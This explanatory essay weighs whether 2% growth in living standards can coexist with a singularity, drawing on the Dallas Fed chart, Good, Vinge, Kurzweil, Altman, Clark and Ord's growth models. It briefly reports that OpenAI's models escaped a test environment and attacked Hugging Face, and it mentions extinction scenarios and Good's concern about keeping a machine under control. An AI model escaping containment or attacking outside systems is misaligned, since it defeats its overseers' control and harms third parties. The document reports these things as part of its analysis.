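# Whether steady growth in living standards is compatible with a coming singularity

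## What the two expectations claim

Many people expect living standards to keep rising at the steady pace of the past century and a half. Some of them, and some of their critics, also expect a technological singularity, by which they usually mean an explosion in machine intelligence that abruptly changes the economy. Whether the two expectations are compatible depends on what each claims and for which years.

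The public argument is mostly between two camps, which Pethokoukis (2026) sorts by geography in *How fast is transformative AI approaching?* The "San Francisco Consensus" is that machines will far exceed human ability fairly soon, for good or ill. The "Acela Corridor Consensus", named after the train between Washington and Boston, is held mostly by economists at banks, government institutions and think tanks. They regard AI as an important technology of a familiar kind and see no strong evidence of a break in history.

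### Income per person and the 2% trend

Economists usually approximate living standards by gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, corrected for inflation and divided by its population. This is an average, and economists dispute how well it tracks the way people live. Over long periods, GDP per person rises mainly because productivity rises, meaning that people produce more per hour of work. Syverson, in *Understanding AI and productivity*, compares productivity growth to a speed limit on material living standards.

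The level of income is the amount per person, which was about $85,000 in the United States in 2024. The growth rate is the percentage by which that level rises each year. At 1.9%, an income of $85,000 becomes $86,615 after a year. An invention can raise the level once and leave the growth rate where it was. If a country becomes 3% richer in this way and then returns to growing at 1.9%, it stays 3% richer than it would otherwise have been.

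Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. If income starts at y and grows at a rate g, then after t years it is y × (1 + g)^t, and it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. For g = 0.019 that gives 0.693 / 0.0188, or about 37 years. The doubling time does not depend on the starting level. Going from $4,000 to $8,000 takes 37 years, and so does going from $32,000 to $64,000, although the later doubling adds eight times as many dollars. The curve therefore gets steeper on an ordinary graph, but it is a straight line on a ratio scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes. Economists say growth accelerates only when the percentage rate itself rises, though people often call anything that shoots upward "exponential".

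American income per person has closely followed a straight line on a ratio scale. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026), a growth economist at Stanford, puts the growth rate at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Jones's February 2026 slides of the same title plot the series on this scale beside a line that rises by 2.0% a year. Other economists prefer 1.9%. This small difference compounds: between 1870 and 2024, growth of 1.9% a year multiplies income by about 18, and growth of 2.0% by about 21.

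Economists are surprised that electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet don't seem to have changed the long-run growth rate. Timothy Taylor, in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), takes up Jones's example that the computing power on an ordinary desk increased about 100-million-fold after the early 1970s. Taylor asks whether anyone who knew in 1970 that this was coming would have forecast another half-century of 2% growth.

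This record may show that the growth rate barely responds to any single technology. Jones's slides also raise the possibility that the great inventions kept growth from slowing, and that the economy may need AI as the next one just to stay at 2%. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) had already attributed part of American growth since the 1950s to forces that cannot last, such as rising educational attainment and a rising rate of investment in ideas. The expectation of steady growth is therefore a forecast that could fail even without a singularity, because growth could slow.

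### The Dallas Fed's four lines

In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a short article that shows both expectations, written by two members of its research staff in their own names. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, 2025) plots American GDP per person from 1870 to 2024, when it grew at about 1.9% a year, and extends the series to 2050 in four ways.

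An orange line extends the trend: AI turns out to be the latest in a series of technologies that keep living standards improving at the historical rate. A green line adds a modest boost from AI. A red line shows a benign singularity, in which machines get smarter at an increasing rate until they can produce everything and scarcity ends. A purple line shows the malign version, in which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, turns against people and drives them extinct. (Strictly, income per person has no value once there are no persons; a line that falls to zero is a way of drawing the end.)

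Wynne and Derr see little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either extreme. They call the green line the more reasonable scenario but attach no probabilities. The political scientist Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objects that a central bank should not have drawn the red and purple lines, because they are not based on a model or regression. He is right that they lack this basis, and Wynne and Derr themselves call the lines hypothetical. The date when the lines leave the trend, just after 2027 in Richey's description, is therefore not a forecast.

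Accounts of the green line differ on the size of the boost. Wynne and Derr write that AI might raise annual productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points for a decade. Added to 1.9%, that makes 2.2%, provided that hours worked per person do not change. KfW (2026), the German development bank, also lists the Dallas figure as 0.3 points. But the columnist Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, reports growth of 2.1% for ten years, and Richey reads the boost as 0.2 points. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* gives both a rise from 1.9% to 2.1% and a boost of 0.3 points, which do not add up. Rounding could explain the mismatch, since a trend of 1.86% and a boost of 0.27 points make 2.13%, which rounds to 2.1%. A change of figures does not explain it, because the only revision to Wynne and Derr's article, in November 2025, added references. The safest figure is 0.3 points,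 which appears in their own text.

The difference matters little. If income grows by 2.2% a year for ten years and then by 1.9% again, it will be about 3% above the trend in 2050. With a starting income of $85,000, that is about $4,100 a year. A boost of 0.2 percentage points would add about $2,700, and Moneywise estimates $2,900. All three amounts fit Wynne and Derr's phrase "only a few thousand dollars".

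The choice of 0.3 matters far more. It is the bottom of the range estimated by economists at Goldman Sachs, who think the boost could be between 0.3 and 3.0 points a year over the decade after widespread adoption, with a median of 1.5. Compounded the same way, a boost of 1.5 points would put income about 16% above trend in 2050, and 3.0 points would put it about 34% above. KfW lists the Dallas figure alongside lower forecasts of 0.1 points from the Congressional Budget Office and 0.064 from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank complained, according to Moneywise, that the chart leaves out the possibility of AI being a "damp squib" with negligible gains.

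All these boosts are temporary, so they leave living standards higher but not growing faster. Wynne and Derr think, however, that AI might bring a lasting increase in the growth rate if it speeds up the discovery of new ideas. Their evidence is the 2024 Nobel Prize for an AI model that predicts protein structures, Google's "AI co-scientist" and press reports about drug discovery, some of which they call anecdotal.

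The data since then have not settled even the small question of whether the orange or the green line is right. American productivity grew by about 2.4% a year over the three years to mid-2026, up from 1.5% in the 2010s, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). That rise is three times the boost on the green line, but it began before most companies had adopted AI. Moneywise reports that in March 2026 Goldman Sachs still found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the whole economy.

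A newer set of scenarios fills the wide gap between green and red on the chart. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from an institute of the AI company Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the American economy to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. AI leaves GDP in 2030 higher than it would otherwise have been by 1.6%, 8.3% and 32% respectively. In the extreme case, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year, fast enough to double output in five years. They too attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They note that their model cannot produce a mathematical singularity because it leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

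Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark was less reserved, telling officials at the IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026 that "the singularity is here," according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). He cited an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which US GDP reaches $44 trillion in 2030, up from $30.8 trillion now. This appears to be the extreme case of Korinek and colleagues, since four years of 2% growth with a further 32% on top gives almost exactly $44 trillion. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) adds that he made the figure conditional on the technology continuing to improve. The same path can thus count as a singularity for Clark but fall short of one for the economists who modelled it. Under either usage, growth of 15% a year would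 end the 2% trend.

### Three claims that people run together

"Things will keep getting better" can mean that living standards will be higher at some future date than they are now (the claim of improvement), or that they will keep rising at about the past rate, near 2% a year (the claim of steady growth). The claim of a singularity is separate from both. The four lines show which of the three claims can be true together.

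| Line on the chart | Income per person in 2050, relative to 2024 | Improvement | Steady growth | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend (1.9% a year) | 1.63 times | yes | yes | no |
| AI boost (2.2% for ten years, then 1.9%) | 1.68 times | yes | yes, nearly | no |
| Benign singularity | far above the trend | yes | only until the break | yes |
| Extinction | nobody left | no | only until the break | yes |

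The red line shows both improvement and a singularity, so someone can expect a singularity and also expect her grandchildren to be richer than she is without contradicting herself. The purple line shows that a singularity does not guarantee improvement.

If "singularity" means something that changes the economy abruptly, growth cannot stay near 2% through one, whether the change is for the better or the worse. This is true by definition, so no evidence about AI could change it. But steady growth can last until the singularity arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that income per person grows by 1.9% a year until 2040 and by 30% a year after that. By 2050 it would be nearly 19 times its 2024 level, a slightly larger proportional increase than the one between 1870 and 2024. An economist looking back from 2039 would still see a straight line on a ratio scale, with no sign of the coming break.

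A forecast of steady growth needs an end date before anyone can say what it conflicts with. *AI's phony war?*, from Faster, Please!, reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve project GDP growth of under 2% a year for the next decade, and Goldman Sachs slightly more than 2%. Those projections rule out an economic singularity within the decade, but they don't extend to 2045. In conversation, people usually leave out the end date, so "growth will continue at 2%" sounds like a claim about all future time, which hardly any forecaster has made.

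### Three questions about compatibility

Calling the two expectations compatible may mean that both can be true of the same future. Whether they can depends on how abrupt a change must be to count as a singularity, and on whether the period of steady growth overlaps with the singularity.

The question may also be whether the same reasons can support both expectations. Two claims can both be true even if the best argument for one counts against the other. If someone expects 2% growth because electricity and computers never changed the trend, that seems to be a reason to doubt that AI will change it. Yet Jones accepts the same 150 years of stability and still finds it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected AI to improve significantly by 2030 and economic outcomes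 to stay near existing trends. The institute described these expectations as apparently in tension, and some of the economists explained them by the slow and uneven spread of gains from AI. Whether that explanation is compatible with a later singularity or is a reason to doubt one depends on how economies turn new abilities into output.

A final question is whether one person can give both expectations a high probability at the same time. It isn't enough that both could come true together, since a die can also show six ten times in a row, and nobody should expect that. Examples of people who seem to hold both expectations also need dates. Clark, who announced the singularity in October 2026, was "relatively bearish on AI-fueled economic growth" in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), an interview from that March. The statements are a year and a half apart,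 so he may have changed his mind.

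## What people mean by a singularity

Writers use the word "singularity" for different things, so when Clark announces one and sceptics answer that none has begun, they may not disagree about any fact. The word can mean the steep part of a long acceleration in technology, a point beyond which people can no longer predict the future, or an intelligence explosion in which machines design better machines. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity goes to infinity or a formula breaks down, but few people who apply the word to history mean it this literally.

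The word "singularity" has been applied to technological progress since at least the 1950s. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought von Neumann was still talking about ordinary progress, not superhuman minds.

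In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) sorts the later theories into schools by what they claim. For each school, he identifies a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so it changes faster now than it did 500 years ago | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date its milestones | Kurzweil |
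| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make a future that differs in kind | Nobody less intelligent can predict anything about that future | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter minds | The loop runs away at machine speed, far past human ability | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who predicts the world of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts the strong horizon claim, because she is predicting what minds smarter than hers will do. She also contradicts the strong explosion claim, according to which progress would exceed the old trend once machines did the research.

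He sets aside definitions that have no argument behind them, such as the "inflection point" of the Extropians, a group of technology optimists. They defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, after which progress continues at a falling pace.

### Kurzweil's accelerating change

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so quickly and deeply that it permanently transforms human life. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Kurzweil expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and people to merge with computers around 2045. Kurzweil makes his predictions by extending trends. LessWrong, an online forum where AI is a longstanding topic, lists computer chips, internet speed, gene sequencing and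 the resolution of brain scans among the trends he uses.

Kurzweil treats rising living standards and the singularity as parts of one smooth process. No date on an exponential curve is special in itself, so 2045 matters only because the curve crosses some threshold then. A long record of compounding improvement can therefore be evidence for both rising living standards and a singularity.

Whether this process includes *steady* growth depends on what "faster" means. If it means only that each year adds more dollars than the last, an economist would call the same path steady growth. But in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing. If he is right and income follows technology closely, the 2% trend must end, though smoothly.

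So far income has followed technology very loosely. Desktop computing rose 100-million-fold in half a century, according to the figure Taylor takes from Jones, which is about 27 doublings. Income per person growing at 1.9% a year doubles about one and a third times in 50 years. Someone could accept Kurzweil's curves for computing and still expect 2% growth for decades, as long as income keeps following technology this loosely.

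### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in a passage that Vinge quotes. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

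He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on the date. Its weak step is the inference that a machine able to design better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Yudkowsky's strong version makes this step explicit by comparing the process to a nuclear chain reaction. Let k be the average number of further improvements, of similar size, that each improvement triggers. If k is below one, the chain dies out after an average of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) improvements, including the first, which is 10 when k is 0.9. If k is above one, the sum grows without bound, and the process continues until it reaches a physical limit.

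A value above one still doesn't determine how sudden the process would be. With k = 1.1, every round brings 10% more improvements than the round before. If a round takes ten years, the number of improvements per round grows by about 1% a year, which is slower than American incomes have grown. If a round takes a week, that number is about 142 times higher after a year. Yudkowsky expects rounds at the pace of transistors rather than neurons, and this assumption about speed makes his version a threat to steady growth.

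Good writes about intelligence and makes no claim about income. After his "last invention," the machines would go on inventing. People might become much richer, or they might lose everything if the machine were not docile. To conclude that an intelligence explosion would end 2% growth, one must also assume that output rises quickly when machines get smarter.

The philosopher David Thorstad offers a more exact definition in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, and it has three parts:

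1. Artificial agents become able to raise their own general intelligence.
2. For a sustained period their intelligence grows at an accelerating rate, and it quickly exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude.
3. This produces a discontinuity in human history, after which the fate of humanity depends largely on its dealings with artificial agents.

Thorstad doubts that the growth in the explosion would last. His definition is useful even to people who disagree with him, because it separates self-improvement, which may be slow, from the explosion and from the effect on history. Steady growth in living standards can easily coexist with self-improvement. It would be very surprising alongside the effect on history, but the definition doesn't mention GDP, so the two don't conflict by definition, as they would if a singularity were defined by its effect on the economy.

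### Vinge's horizon

Vinge presented his essay at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought such intelligence might come from computers, large networks and their users, close links between people and machines, or biology.

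Vinge's main analogy is to evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can mentally simulate a "what if" and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Superhuman minds would run such simulations even faster. Progress that people had expected to take a million years might then take a century, and the change might come "in the blink of an eye". Vinge called this a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules."

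Vinge combined ideas from all three schools. He dated the event by extending the steady trend in computer hardware, as Kurzweil would, and he took from Good the idea of a runaway growth in machine intelligence. He added the idea of a point beyond which the future can't be foreseen, a problem he and other science-fiction writers had met when they tried to write plausible stories about it.

Vinge also described a world in which the singularity never comes. Engineers fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing computers, and hardware levels off in the early 2000s. He thought people would probably regard the result as a golden age, but it would also be "an end of progress". His alternative to a singularity was therefore eventual stagnation, not indefinite growth of 2%. Hardware did not level off that early. Jones's suggestion that the economy may need AI just to stay at 2% is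 a milder version of the same idea.

### Whether a horizon rules out expecting growth

Vinge's meaning seems to yield a short argument that nobody can hold both expectations:

1. Nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity.
2. "Living standards will keep rising after the singularity" is a prediction about that world.
3. So nobody who expects a singularity can reasonably expect living standards to keep rising after it.

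The conclusion is about what people can reasonably expect. Even if the argument works, living standards might keep rising after a singularity, but nobody would have had good grounds to predict this.

A forecast of continued growth is a prediction about the world after the singularity only if it extends past the singularity. A young worker makes such a forecast if she expects a singularity in 2045 and counts on the 2% growth trend to support her pension in 2070.

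The remaining claim is that nobody can predict anything at all. Yudkowsky explains the reasoning behind it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue will move, you must play chess as well as it does. This is right about the moves, but a weak player facing Deep Blue can still predict with great confidence that she will lose, because she knows that it plays to win and plays better than she does.

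A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* makes a similar point about other creatures. Some cope with humans well enough to survive, often at our expense, without understanding human thought at all. People might likewise understand a few simple things about how superhuman minds behave. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because it leaves out the creatures whose expectations about humans failed and that did not survive.

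Economic history offers better evidence that income can be predictable even when inventions are not. In 1870 nobody could have described antibiotics or the internet, let alone said when they would arrive, yet extending a 2% growth trend to 2024 would have given nearly the right figure for American income. Vinge would presumably reply that human minds made all those inventions, and that this is about to change.

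Vinge thought some things about the world after the singularity could be predicted. He wrote that it would involve networks of extremely high bandwidth, listed human extinction among the possibilities, and looked for the "best guesses" about it. If that world were totally unpredictable, pessimists could not say that people will probably be dead, any more than optimists could say that people will be richer.

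The weaker premise that people's current models will fail is still defensible, and it is close to Vinge's actual words. Someone who accepts it can no longer use 150 years of 2% growth as evidence about the period after the singularity, and needs other grounds for a forecast, such as knowledge of the machines' goals. In the Deep Blue example, the spectator can predict the result only if she knows what the machine is trying to achieve. People could likewise predict human prosperity in outline if they knew that superhuman machines would aim at it. If they know only that the machines are very capable, they can infer that the machines will probably achieve their goals, but not what will happen to human incomes.

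This kind of uncertainty weakens the expectation of steady growth far more than the expectation of improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that a person thinks every average growth rate between −10% and +30% a year is equally likely after the singularity. She then gives a 75% chance to growth above zero but only a 2.5% chance to a rate between 1.5% and 2.5%. A different range would change the 75%, possibly by a lot, but a narrow band around the old trend would still get little probability in any wide spread of rates.

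### A singularity that comes gradually

The most prominent people who now say a singularity has begun describe it as gradual. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity*, which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expects people to marvel at each new AI ability, get used to it and then demand the next. Progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, he writes, "but it's one smooth curve". He expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, but that in other ways the decade will probably be unlike any before it.

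Altman describes the same smooth curve as Kurzweil, along with a modest version of Good's loop in which AI tools help researchers build better AI, and robots may one day build more robots and the factories and data centres that AI needs. He calls the present stage "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". *Past the event horizon* (Kahn, 2025) takes Altman's phrase "event horizon" to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. That reading is a little stronger than Altman's essay supports, since he grants that the present stage differs from a system rewriting its own code unaided.

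Altman keeps Vinge's phrase but little of its meaning. Vinge meant a point at which our models must be discarded, but Altman still reasons from them. He forecasts AI with original insights in 2026 and useful robots in 2027, and he argues from the industrial revolution that people will find new things to do. He may be thinking of a different feature of black holes, which is that a traveller falling into a very large one notices nothing special while crossing the event horizon.

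Altman's smooth curve is not steady growth either. He writes that if AI could do a decade's research in a year, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". He expects the world to get richer so quickly that governments can consider policies they never could before. So he expects both improvement and a singularity, but not growth at the old pace.

*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes Altman's essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi objects that Altman is trying to convince readers that all will be fine when the default is that it won't be. The objection is fair, because a smooth transition can still end terribly. Altman himself says the first thing to do is solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act on what people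 really want.

By July 2026 Altman was saying "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez reports this along with an objection from Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group. OpenAI's models had just escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but Jackson pointed out that they were still pursuing a task people had set, and that OpenAI could shut them down. He thinks a singularity requires AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself. None of the three schools, however, defines the singularity by whether people control the AI. People also blur the schools together in ordinary use. The same article, for example, credits Kurzweil with the claim that progress becomes impossible to predict, which Yudkowsky's scheme assigns to Vinge.

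Clark's lecture in October 2026 also belongs to the gradual camp, despite its title, "Inside the Event Horizon". *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), where he published the text, places us in "the early stages of the singularity", which treats the singularity as a period rather than a point. His mechanism is Good's loop with people still involved. Asianet Newsable reports that he expects better AI to help researchers make discoveries, which would improve technology and infrastructure and so allow more capable AI. Human scientists would supervise hundreds or thousands of AI experts. According to Report, which describes his singularity as AI development outpacing human control, he also expects its speed to feel "confusing and disorienting".

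The growth rates he has mentioned are lower than the word "singularity" suggests. In March 2025 he predicted growth of 3–5% a year and rejected talk of 20–30% because, according to the summary of his interview on Conversations with Tyler, he thought the physical world would hold growth back. The extreme scenario he cited to the IMF implies average growth of a little over 9% a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but is less than half the lowest rate he had rejected.

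Along with the word "singularity", Altman and Clark keep Good's feedback loop in an early and partly human form, but they drop the wall that gave Vinge's singularity its name. They describe something like the symptoms Vinge expected *before* the event, when automation would take over higher and higher kinds of work and radical ideas would quickly become commonplace. By Thorstad's definition, the singularity would not have begun, because no discontinuity in human history has followed.

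Steady growth is compatible with a singularity for now because they apply the word to the start of the process. If the singularity began in 2025 or 2026, it began while American incomes were still growing at close to their usual rate. But both men expect the process to speed up growth later, and growth would then no longer be steady.

### Deutsch's unbounded progress

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the singularity while holding that progress has no upper bound, whereas most sceptics expect progress to disappoint. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can solve any problem the laws of physics allow them to solve, given the right knowledge, and can go on creating knowledge for ever.

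Deutsch's case against a singularity rests on universality. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks people are universal in a similar way, because they can create and understand any explanation. If so, no mind could be as far beyond our understanding as ours is beyond a goldfish's. An AI might think faster and remember more, but it could not use ideas that people are inherently unable to understand. People could also add speed and memory to their own brains, and if everyone thought a million times faster, nobody would feel rushed.

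This answers the strongest reading of Vinge's horizon, that the future is closed to us because our minds are of the wrong kind. It is less effective against Good, because two minds may be able to understand the same things even if one needs a day and the other a thousand years, and an economy depends on how quickly and cheaply its problems get solved. Deutsch accepts that knowledge may grow exponentially or even faster, but he denies a break because he assumes that people will speed up along with their machines. That assumption is a forecast about who gets the enhancements and when, and universality alone cannot establish it. If the machines speed up decades before the people do, most people could live through something very like a singularity even though no idea is beyond them in principle.

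Deutsch doesn't support the 2% trend either. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that nobody can foresee the content of future knowledge, since foreseeing it would mean already having it. On this view, people have always faced a horizon beyond which they can't predict, and the arrival of AI does not create one. Progress can also stop, as it has in many past societies, if people suppress criticism and new ideas. He therefore gives reasons to think that living standards can rise without limit and without a singularity, but no reason to expect any particular rate.

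## When a smooth curve amounts to a sudden change

Altman describes the singularity as one smooth curve and still expects it to end the old pace of growth. These views are compatible because a smooth curve can change people's lives abruptly. People who argue about whether AI progress will be "discontinuous" may mean any of four things.

| Meaning of "discontinuity" | Illustration | Possible on an unbroken curve? |
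|---|---|---|
| Literal jump | Income doubles overnight without passing through the amounts in between | No |
| Lasting change in the growth rate | Growth goes from 2% to 10% a year and stays there | Yes: the line bends but doesn't break |
| Departure from trend | Income gains in one year what the old trend would have added in thirty | Yes, if the rise is steep enough |
| Finite-time singularity | A formula for income goes to infinity in 2075 | Yes, at every date before 2075 |

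Statisticians publish economic figures for quarters and years, so a very fast rise between two figures would look the same as a literal jump.

Departures from trend are easier to measure. If income has been growing by 2% a year and then rises by 24% in a single year, it has grown by eleven years' worth in one, which puts it ten years ahead of its trend. To get a hundred years ahead in one year, it would have to rise more than sevenfold.

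An intelligence explosion does not require a sudden jump in AI progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as an acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, accepts in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that the feedback loop behind such an explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. But if the steps sped up enough, people living through them might not be able to tell them from a discontinuity.

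### A curve with no jumps that reaches infinity

Suppose the percentage growth rate of income is proportional to its level. Let y be income relative to today, and let growth start at 2% a year. Then dy/dt = 0.02 × y², so y = 50 / (50 − t), where t is the number of years from now. The growth rate is 1 / (50 − t).

| Year | Income (today = 1) | Growth rate | Income if growth had stayed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
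| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 4% | 1.6 |
| 40 | 5 | 10% | 2.2 |
| 45 | 10 | 20% | 2.4 |
| 49 | 50 | 100% | 2.6 |

The first doubling of income takes 25 years, and the next ones take 12.5, 6.25, 3.1, 1.6 and 0.8 years. Each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years, and the formula reaches infinity at year 50. This is hyperbolic growth. Income never jumps before year 50, because you can make its change as small as you like by choosing a short enough interval.

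The curve is hard to tell from steady growth early on. After ten years, income is only about 2.5% higher than under steady growth, a gap that ordinary good luck could easily explain. But a child who starts school in year 37 and leaves in year 49 sees incomes rise 13-fold, not far short of the 18-fold rise in the United States between 1870 and 2024.

Whether this counts as a discontinuity depends on the trend one extends. Someone who still expects 2% growth in year 45 will see income move more than ten years ahead of that trend within twelve months, while someone who has recognized the hyperbola will see no departure from the expected path. The curve even counts as a slow takeoff by the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition, because output doubles within four years (from year 42 to year 46) before it first doubles within one (from year 48 to year 49).

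American income has not followed such a curve, because its growth rate has shown no lasting rise. The example shows only that growth without sudden jumps can still amount to a sudden change.

### Ord on what a singularity requires

The same kind of equation appears in models of AI that improves AI. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), works out which of these models really lead to infinity. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, starts from the usual form. Let A be the capability of an AI system, and suppose that it rises at the rate

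dA/dt = k × A^r

where k is a constant and r measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. When r is 1, capability grows exponentially. When r is between 0 and 1, it grows more slowly than that; with r = ½, for example, it grows with the square of time. When r is above 1, capability follows a hyperbola and reaches infinity at a finite date. The income example has r = 2 and k = 0.02.

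In this family of equations, every curve that outruns all exponentials also has a singularity. Ord shows that this is a side effect of the formula. He replaces it with dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function, and calculates how long A takes to climb to infinity. A small gain dA takes a time of dA / f(A), so the whole climb from the starting level A₀ takes

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

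If this integral is finite, the curve has a singularity at t*. In the income example, the integral of dy / (0.02 × y²) from 1 to infinity is 50. For exponential growth, the integral is infinite, because A must double infinitely many times and every doubling takes the same amount of time.

Some functions fall between these two cases. If f(A) = A × log A, the integral is infinite, so there is no singularity, but A grows as a double exponential, A₀^(e^t), which eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential. The growth rate itself grows exponentially, so it eventually passes any finite level without ever becoming infinite. A growth rate that starts at 2% and rises by 2% of itself each year reaches 4% after 35 years and 8% after 70.

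Kurzweil, who popularized the idea of the singularity, favoured this formula because he thought a mathematical singularity unlikely. Ord points out in a footnote that Kurzweil found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world.

With continuous equations, this middle zone is very narrow. Raising log A to the power 1.01 is enough to bring back the singularity. But each round of a real feedback loop takes time, because an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute anything. Ord calls this time the generation time. If no round can be shorter than some fixed length, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so capability cannot reach infinity by that date.

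Suppose the gains in the income example arrive once a year instead of continuously, and each year's growth rate is 2% times income at the start of that year, measured as a multiple of its original level. After 50 years income is about 18 times its original level, where the continuous formula gives infinity. It passes 500 times by year 55 and a million times by year 57. Income stays finite for ever, but the rise in those last few years would still be very hard to plan for.

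A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed would also double the speed at which these systems worked. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, the next half a year, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

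A singularity requires the rounds to shrink fast enough that their total length is finite. If they last 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, and there is no singularity even if every round multiplies capability enormously. If the rounds do shrink fast enough, the gains can be modest. Each round can add the same fixed amount, or even less than the one before, provided that the gains add up without limit.

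The generation time is easily confused with the doubling time. If a system goes round the loop once a year and doubles more times on each round, its doubling time falls towards zero. But its generation time stays at one year, so it has no singularity.

### How likely Ord thinks a singularity is

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software around it, but he expects these to run out of improvements unless the underlying model also changes. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to develop, and a successor to the most advanced chipmaking machines would take decades.

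Chan and colleagues report that training runs can now take three months or more. Developers may be able to shorten each round of improvement by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by training more efficiently, but nobody knows how much time this can save. If a round could never take less than three months and each one doubled capability, capability would rise at most 16-fold a year.

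Ord therefore treats growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity as the default for a strong feedback loop. In a possible course he sketches, capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, each round of the loop gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can get no shorter, growth settles at a much faster exponential rate, then levels off as capability approaches some ceiling. If income followed the same path, it would grow steadily both before and after the explosion, at very different rates.

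He gives no probability that any of this will happen, and he accepts that the gains may fade early. He also doesn't think measurements can settle the question in advance, because whether a curve has a singularity depends on its whole future course. Weak returns now could be followed by strong ones later, or the reverse. Growth of 10%, 20% and 30% over three successive months would be faster than exponential, but if the rate kept rising by ten points a month, the curve would never reach a singularity.

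The choice of measure can also mislead. The research organization METR estimates a "time horizon" for each AI system, which is how long a task would take a human if the system has a 50% chance of completing it. Ord writes that if this number went to infinity, it would mean only that the system had become perfectly reliable at tasks of that kind. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

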